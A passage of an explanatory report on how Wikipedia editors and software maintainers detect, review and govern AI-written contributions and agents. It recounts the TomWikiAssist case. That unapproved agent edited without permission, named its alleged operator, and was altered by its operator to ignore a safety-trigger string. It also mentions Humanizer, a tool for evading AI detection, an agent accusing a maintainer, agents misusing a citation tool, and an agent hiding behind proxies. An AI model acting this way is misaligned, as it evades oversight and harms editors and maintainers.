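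Reviewers who know that AI produced something may also decide not to read it, and experiments that require everyone to read the work would miss this. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub received no review. AI agents did most of the reviewing that did take place. People were more likely to comment directly on human-written changes to the same projects. The AI-generated changes may have differed in other ways, so knowing that AI wrote them was not necessarily the reason.

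### Guessing from style, behaviour and software

Text on English Wikipedia usually has no label showing whether AI wrote it, so reviewers add their own. Between October 2024 and September 2026, 797 editors placed an "AI-generated" warning on pages 11,882 times, according to *Contextuality and Contradictions*. Three of them placed about 70% of the warnings that the researchers could trace to an editor, so the data largely reflect the habits of a few very active people.

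Many of the clues that AI wrote a text are in its style. In October 2026, Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing listed Markdown, a formatting notation that chatbots often use but Wikipedia does not, among the most common signs. Other common signs were AI-written edit summaries and disclaimers about which sources were available.

What sounds like AI also depends on the setting. Wikipedia's editors often mentioned promotional or enthusiastic writing, while high school and college students in Vermont, whom the same researchers surveyed, more often mentioned neutrality and a lack of opinions. The researchers conclude that people often suspect AI when text doesn't suit its context. This is a problem for newcomers, who often write in an unsuitable tone even when they don't use AI.

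A contributor's behaviour can be better evidence. A reviewer may notice that someone has published four long articles in an hour, or that their English has suddenly become fluent. But people who write offline also publish long texts all at once, and a friend may have corrected the English.

Editors' reasons for the warnings became shorter during 2026. In January and February, 63–78% of warnings came with a reason of at least four words, compared with 20–26% in August and September. From July onwards, more than half of the stated reasons cited the noticeboard for AI problems, often with just a link.

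The noticeboard may contain better evidence than a short reason could, but a newcomer who sees only a link has to find the discussion and work out which part applies to her. Newcomers whose mentors answered a question with a link to a help page had a similar problem. The researchers did not test how often the warnings were right.

People who use LLMs more seem to be better at recognising AI text. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing cites a 2025 study in which heavy users of LLMs correctly judged whether text was AI-generated about 90% of the time, while people who rarely used them did little better than chance. Reviewers who avoid chatbots on principle may therefore be among the worst at recognising AI text.

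Detection software often does well on text that nobody would need software to recognise. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026), in *TSM-Bench*, tested four widely used detectors on English text by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. All four were more than 93% accurate when the model had simply received an instruction to write a Wikipedia article on a given subject. The researchers then gave it more realistic tasks:

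- write or continue a paragraph using retrieved information
- summarise an article for its opening section
- rewrite a biased passage in neutral language

On these tasks, the detectors' accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%. Half of the texts were human-written, so guessing would have given 50%.

Detectors that the researchers trained on these tasks did better, mostly scoring between 80% and 92%, but they scored only about 65% on single sentences that a model had made more neutral. Detectors trained on simple articles relied heavily on superficial features, such as the symbols around section headings.

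The study did not include Pangram, the detector that Wiki Education uses, and newer models may be easier or harder to recognise. But if other detectors have the same weakness, they will detect a whole chatbot-written article published by a newcomer more easily than a paragraph that a veteran used a chatbot to rewrite, even though both editors may have broken the guideline.

Detectors also make mistakes about human writing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tests this by comparing detectors' scores for the same human-written texts before and after professional editing. If a detector responded only to whether AI had written a text, a human editor's corrections should hardly change the score.

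Machine translation can cause many more false alarms. *Contextuality and Contradictions* describes an earlier test in which 14 detectors correctly identified, on average, 96% of human-written texts, but only 76% of texts that people had written in another language and machine-translated into English. Pangram made no mistakes on students' edits from before ChatGPT, but Wiki Education reports that it has wrongly flagged some of their practice work, such as bibliographies.

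### How often a flag is wrong

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong most of the time when it flags a text. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones. The share of its flags that are wrong also depends on how common AI text is:

wrong flags = f × (1 − p) / [f × (1 − p) + s × p]

Here p is the share of texts that AI wrote, s is the share of AI texts that the detector catches (95%), and f is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags (2%). For 10,000 texts, this gives:

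| Share of texts written by AI | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,425 | 170 | 11% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 68% |

The detector is equally good in both rows, but when AI text is rare, human texts are so numerous that the 2% it wrongly flags outnumber the AI texts it catches. The first row is close to Pangram's estimate for new articles and drafts in early 2026. A reviewer who ran the same detector on all edits by long-standing editors might be nearer the second row, where about two-thirds of accusations would be false.

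Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing overlooks the share of pages that AI wrote when it offers the rule of thumb that heavy LLM users, who are 90% accurate, will be wrong about roughly one in ten pages they tag. That would be true if AI had written half of the pages they considered and they recognised AI and human writing equally well. If AI had written 15% of 1,000 pages, they would correctly tag 135 and wrongly tag 85, so nearly four in ten tags would be wrong. In practice they may do better, because they probably concentrate on pages that already look suspicious.

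A reviewer can make his suspicions much more accurate by checking whether a source supports the text. Suppose he checks all 293 flagged texts in the second row and finds that the source fails to support two-thirds of the AI texts and a tenth of the human ones. That leaves about 63 AI texts and 20 human ones with unsupported claims, so the share of wrong suspicions falls from 68% to 24%. He can also remove those claims because they are unsupported, whoever wrote them, without accusing anyone.

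A second detector, or a colleague who agrees that the text "sounds like AI", would help less, because either might react to the same features of the writing.

Editors who write a lot are more likely to have a text wrongly flagged as AI-written at some point. If each text had an independent 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of at least one false flag in 50 texts would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. In reality, false flags probably cluster, so an editor whose natural style resembles a chatbot's might be flagged repeatedly while most editors never are.

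A false accusation can anger the writer, as it did a veteran whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed. It may also end a discussion that would have improved the article. When *Contextuality and Contradictions* asked students why someone might respond to an opinion with "this feels very chatgpt", some thought the person wanted to dismiss the opinion without answering it.

### Why contributors keep quiet

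Reviewers would have to guess far less if contributors disclosed their use of AI. A reviewer who knows that a chatbot drafted a paragraph can go straight to the citations, but the contributor takes a risk by disclosing it.

Suppose a contributor values getting her text into an article at V. If she discloses that AI drafted it, the text has a chance r of staying. If she conceals this, reviewers find out with probability q, remove the text and impose a penalty that costs her L, such as a block. If they don't find out, the text has a chance a of staying. Her expected benefits are:

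disclosing = r × V

concealing = (1 − q) × a × V − q × L

If r is 20%, q is 30% and a is 70%, disclosing is worth 0.20V and concealing is worth 0.49V − 0.30L. She gains by disclosing only if the penalty, L, is at least about as large as the text's value to her, V.

The threat of a penalty may keep veteran editors honest, because they could lose their reputation and special permissions. It has little effect on someone who registered to publish one article and doesn't plan to return. Harsher penalties would therefore mostly influence people who already have reason to be careful, and would also punish anyone reviewers wrongly accuse.

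Making disclosure less risky might work better. If disclosed text had a 50% chance of staying, this contributor would do slightly better by disclosing, even with no penalty for concealment. English Wikipedia can't give LLM-written article text that chance, because disclosing it means admitting to breaking the rule. It could do so for translations and for suggested improvements to a person's own writing, which the guideline allows, but reviewers would have to treat disclosure as a reason to check the text rather than as an admission of wrongdoing.

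Automatic tags avoid the problem as long as people use the tool that adds them. Wikimedia's *machine assistance*, a guide for software designers, says developers should explicitly label machine-created content. Such labels can't help when someone copies text from an ordinary chatbot.

Even WikiVault's users may now have a reason to avoid its tag. Someone who reaches the daily limit could get another translation from a chatbot and paste it in without the tag. Song and colleagues' data end on the day the limit began, so they can't show whether anyone does this.

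People can also use software to hide their use of AI. Humanizer, an add-on for AI agents, removes patterns listed in Wikipedia's own guide to the signs of AI writing. According to *Contextuality and Contradictions*, more than 63,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it by November 2026. Rewording a paragraph this way can remove what would have made a reviewer suspicious, but any claims that its sources don't support remain.

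## Can an AI agent learn from being reverted?

Somebody can change how an agent writes by installing Humanizer, but the agent has not learned from its reviewers. A revert also contains a correction, but that correction can improve the agent's later edits only if someone or something saves it.

A revert can show the retired engineer what was wrong with her sentences about the bridge, prompt her to discuss them on the talk page, or discourage her from editing.

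An agent can use the reviewer's explanation and reply to it if its operator has set it up to read edit summaries and talk pages. Agents have no obvious equivalent of the discouragement newcomers can feel after a revert, since an agent keeps editing at the same pace unless its instructions change or its operator steps in.

### Where a correction can be kept

Suppose an agent adds a sentence to the article on the engineer's town, claiming that the bridge draws visitors from around the world and citing the county survey. A reviewer reverts the edit and explains that the survey doesn't mention visitors.

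An explanation for the revert can help the agent within its current session. An LLM works from its context, which is the instructions, documents and messages it is processing. With the explanation in its context, the agent can drop the reverted claim and may check its other citations more carefully. But using a model doesn't change the model itself, so by default the correction is lost when the session ends.

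Some agents can save notes that their software loads into later sessions, but how much this helps depends on the note. "Check that the source supports every claim" would be useful. "Never cite the county survey" would stop the agent from using a good source, and "avoid the phrase 'from around the world'" would only make its next unsupported claim harder to notice. An operator can also copy a good note to a thousand other agents, which nobody can do with a newcomer's experience.

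The developer has to retrain a model to make a lasting change to it. Retraining takes many examples, so a single revert makes practically no difference. Wikipedia's public page histories could supply those examples. Developers could also train models on the pairs of biased and corrected passages that Ashkinaze and colleagues used to test them.

Finally, the operator may learn something. He can rewrite the agent's instructions, start checking its edits before they go live, or switch it off.

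Researchers could test what an agent retains with better controls than they can use with newcomers, because they can copy an agent exactly. On a private version of Wikipedia, they could revert edits by two identical agents and explain the revert to only one. They would then start new sessions and count the unsupported claims in each agent's next hundred edits. They would have to repeat this many times, since even identical agents produce different text.

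### TomWikiAssist

In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors blocked TomWikiAssist, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial firm, said he sent it to Wikipedia because "a bunch of important stuff" was missing, as quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). According to a post on the agent's own blog, *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), Jacobs gave it a general direction, the agent chose the articles, and he did not review its edits before they went live.

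The agent created articles on Long Bets, a forum for bets about the distant future, and on two topics in AI safety. Editors accepted some of its changes at first, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the episode, describes the Long Bets article as competent but not good enough to survive expert scrutiny. Patrollers recognised the article as AI-written and flagged it on 6 March.

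The agent then added a notice to its user page disclosing that an AI agent ran the account. In another post, *Being Flagged* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), it conceded that the notice should have been there from the start. It also wrote that an editor had pointed out citation errors in one article and that it had fixed them the same day. So the agent could act on a specific correction, at least while the correction was still in its context.

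However, better citations could not have prevented the block. Lebleu, who also proposed the March 2026 guideline, blocked the account for being an unapproved bot, and its new articles also broke the rule then in force against generating articles from scratch. The useful lesson, mainly for Jacobs, was that somebody had to ask for permission first.

Around the time of the block, an editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped posting. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked on the account's talk page what it had been for. The agent answered at length and named its alleged operator. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. According to The Wikipedian, the editor who had used the string then searched the agent's public code and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. If so, the operator made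 the clearest lasting change in the affair, which made the agent harder to stop but did not improve its editing.

The agent next posted a complaint on its talk page, citing Wikipedia's policies on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and asked an uninvolved editor to file it formally. An administrator then removed its access to that page too. On its blog, the agent accepted the block as fair but objected to the questions about who was behind it. Jacobs later conceded that he may have suggested that the agent write about the episode.

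IBTimes UK reports that in one post, the agent attributed its conduct to a "motivated reasoning failure mode". It had adopted an interpretation of the rules that let it continue without approval. A human newcomer who wrote this would probably have learned something, but the post is much weaker evidence that the agent did, because an LLM can write a convincing analysis of its mistake without saving anything that would prevent the next one.

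The same is true of apologies. In February 2026, an agent in a dispute over its code published a post accusing a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, of "gatekeeping" and prejudice. Willison (2026) reports that it then apologized. A maintainer would have to see how the agent handled later rejections to know whether the apology meant anything.

### What the operator and the editors argued

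Jacobs thought the ban was an overreaction, and he objected to the use of the string and to editors' attempts to identify him. In an interview excerpted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), he described people as "quite disoriented and terrified" by the agent, though he was trying to empathise with them. According to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, he also thought Wikipedians were refusing to face up to new tools.

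Since mid-February, editors had been discussing how to protect Wikipedia from agents. Some argued that the existing rule against bot-like editing was enough. Others replied that an agent doesn't have to edit quickly and can easily pass for a person. One editor thought it made no practical difference whether TomWikiAssist was a real agent or a human pretending to be one. Lebleu told Adair that an agent could cause disruption on a much larger scale than a person could, even a person using an LLM.

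The editors have the better argument about the block, since even the agent wrote on its blog that it had broken the rule. Jacobs has a stronger case on privacy. Wikipedia lets people edit under pseudonyms and strictly forbids revealing their identities. Editors must be able to hold an operator accountable, but they can do that through a pseudonymous account without learning the operator's name.

### Making the operator answerable

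Bots make as many as 16.5% of the edits on English Wikipedia, according to Reeves and Simperl (2025), in *Machines in the Margins*. They mostly do repetitive work such as fixing links. Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, requires their operators to go through an approval process:

1. The operator, who should be an editor in good standing, describes exactly what the bot will do and shows that other editors want it done.
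2. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled volunteers, typically allows a short trial. The operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes.
3. If the trial goes well, the group approves that one task. A completely new task usually needs another request.

The bot's user page must identify the operator's account. The operator remains responsible for the bot's edits, for repairing damage and for making sure someone answers questions. Operators should not use the bot's account to reply to messages about the bot, so TomWikiAssist's long explanations on its talk page would have been inappropriate even if it had been an approved bot.

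Under this system, the bot doesn't have to learn anything. According to Reeves and Simperl, the first Wikipedia bot created articles from US census results. If such a bot put the wrong number in every article, its operator could correct one line of the program and run it again. But an operator who tells an LLM agent to "check every citation" can't be sure that it will do so on each of its next thousand edits. A short trial therefore predicts an agent's later edits less reliably than a bot's.

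With rare exceptions, the policy also bars unsupervised bots from making changes that would normally need human judgement, including even spelling corrections. An agent that chose its own subjects and wrote about them would have had little chance of approval before the March 2026 guideline, and has even less now.

Approval makes operators answerable only if they come forward. On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. An administrator could block the account, but nobody could find the operator to explain the rules.

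In the OpenAI case, the operator was probably also the model's developer. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's finding that the unapproved edits were not on pages that general readers see and almost all were tests. According to Greig, some of the edits were attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. Agents also left notes about their tasks on a public notepad that the Foundation hosts, though the notes did not seem to lead to coordination.

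Reverting a test edit on an obscure page would have achieved little. A complaint to OpenAI could achieve more, because the company can change its agents' instructions and retrain its models.

### How software projects treat agents

Maintainers of open-source software also review strangers' work, and AI agents already send them many pull requests. The largest collection of these, AIDev, contains 932,791 from 116,211 projects, according to *VeeReview* (2026). *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that AIDev identifies agents' pull requests from bot accounts, labels and records of who made each change. It therefore misses pull requests from users who hide that they used an agent.

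Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, made one of the fairest comparisons with human work. They found 567 pull requests from early 2025 that carried the label of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They compared these with 567 unlabelled pull requests that the same people had submitted to the same projects:

| | With Claude Code | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Merged (accepted into the project) | 83.8% | 91.0% |
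| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Share of merged requests that needed no revision | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Median lines of code added | 48 | 24 |
| Median length of description | 355 words | 56 words |

Comparing the same people's work largely rules out the contributor's reputation as an explanation for the seven-point gap in merging, which was statistically significant. The time to merge did not differ significantly, and neither did the amount of revision when a change needed any. The researchers did not measure how long maintainers spent reading, and a longer change with a description six times as long could easily take longer to read.

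These people were probably not typical newcomers. The researchers dropped 176 pull requests because they could not find enough other work by the same authors, which would have excluded many first-time contributors. The median wait of about an hour also suggests that many authors were project members.

Agents do worse in some other samples. In projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), maintainers merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests, or 61%, according to *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports a higher rejection rate, 46%, for bug fixes by four agents.

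Acceptance rates also vary by agent. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found average rates of 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot. Quality may not explain the whole difference, because if users of one agent discard its bad attempts before opening a pull request, those attempts never count as rejections. Current agents would probably do better, since the pull requests in AIDev's commonly used subset date from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026).

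*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at where in the process agents lose out. It compared agents' and people's attempts to make programs run faster, in the same projects. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' changes and 53% of the people's. Once approved, nearly all were merged, whoever wrote them. Of the changes without approval, 12% of the agents' and 61% of the people's still went in. Together, these figures imply the following merge rates:

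agents = 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.12 ≈ 41%

people = 0.53 × 0.96 + 0.47 × 0.61 ≈ 80%

But when a person's change was merged without approval, its author had merged it 88% of the time. These self-merges account for about 25 of the 80 percentage points, and an outsider to the project wouldn't have permission to make them. Without them, the gap between people and agents shrinks from 39 points to about 13, so part of the apparent penalty for AI comes from insiders being able to merge their own changes.

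When an agent submitted changes through its own bot account, acceptance also rose with the project's track record with that agent. Maintainers may learn to trust the agent or to give it suitable tasks, or projects that dislike its work may stop using it. None of these explanations requires the agent to have learned anything.

### Why code gives agents better feedback

When an agent submits a pull request, the project usually builds the program and tests it automatically. If a test fails, the agent can read the error message, change the code and try again within minutes. It gets precise feedback during the session, before a maintainer has spent any time on the change.

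Wikipedia has no such test for the sentence about the bridge's visitors. Software can easily check that the county survey exists. *Being Flagged* describes how the agent made similar checks by looking up papers in scholarly databases, and says the agent also compared its claims with the sources. Comparing claims with sources matters more, because the most common fault in the articles Wiki Education audited was a real source that did not support the sentence citing it. But an agent that misreads a source when writing may misread it again when checking.

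Tests don't show whether a project's maintainers want a change, though. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study of rejected agent pull requests in which duplicates and reviewers abandoning the request were among the main causes, along with failing builds and tests. Watanabe and colleagues examined 92 rejections and found that 11 happened because someone had chosen a different solution, while only one was explicitly due to a lack of confidence in AI-written code.

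Nobody gave a reason in 59 of the 92 cases. Neither an agent nor its operator can learn much from a request closed without comment. But some authors may have closed their own requests and needed no explanation. The researchers also did not classify the rejected human work, so it is unclear whether people who used the agent got fewer explanations than people who didn't.

### Who leaves after a rejection

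The prediction that rejected contributors leave hardly applies to agents. An agent stops editing when an administrator blocks it or its operator switches it off, and when it stops, Wikipedia doesn't lose a future reviewer or mentor. An agent that keeps submitting after a hundred rejections would count as a survivor in Halfaker and colleagues' measure. Anyone who repeats their study would therefore need to separate agents from people first.

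Explaining a revert to an agent can still be worthwhile if the agent is going to keep editing. The reviewers' expected saving is:

saving = k × N × d × t

Here k is the chance that the correction carries over to later edits, N is the number of those edits, d is the fall in the share that are faulty, and t is the time reviewers spend on each faulty edit. Suppose an agent will make 200 more edits, an explanation that carries over would cut the faulty share from 30% to 15%, and each faulty edit takes reviewers 15 minutes. The expected saving is then k × 200 × 0.15 × 15, or 450 × k minutes. Even if k is only 1%, the expected saving is 4.5 minutes, which is more than a three-minute explanation takes.

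Blocking the agent would save 900 minutes by preventing all 60 faulty edits. It would also prevent the 140 sound edits, but under the March guideline reviewers could remove any article text in them anyway. After a block, an explanation is useful only if it reaches the operator.

The operator may be worth reaching. Jacobs wanted to fill gaps in Wikipedia, which is a good reason to become an editor. He might have been willing to write an article himself if someone had shown him how, although his comments suggest he was more interested in what the agent could do.

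Losing an editor who pastes in a chatbot's answer is more clearly a loss to Wikipedia than losing an agent, because she already reads the page and submits the edit herself. A mentor's reply made newcomers slightly more likely to keep editing, and it could help her in a way it could not help an agent.

People who submit agent-written code to software projects often write good code themselves. Maintainers merged 91% of the unlabelled work by the people in Watanabe and colleagues' sample, and a project that banned those people for using Claude Code would have lost that work too. The study did not examine whether people contributed less after a rejection. Researchers could find out by comparing the later contributions of people whose first agent-written change was rejected with those of people whose similar change was accepted. They should count work done with and without an agent separately,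 since someone who gives up the agent but keeps contributing has responded much as a maintainer would hope.
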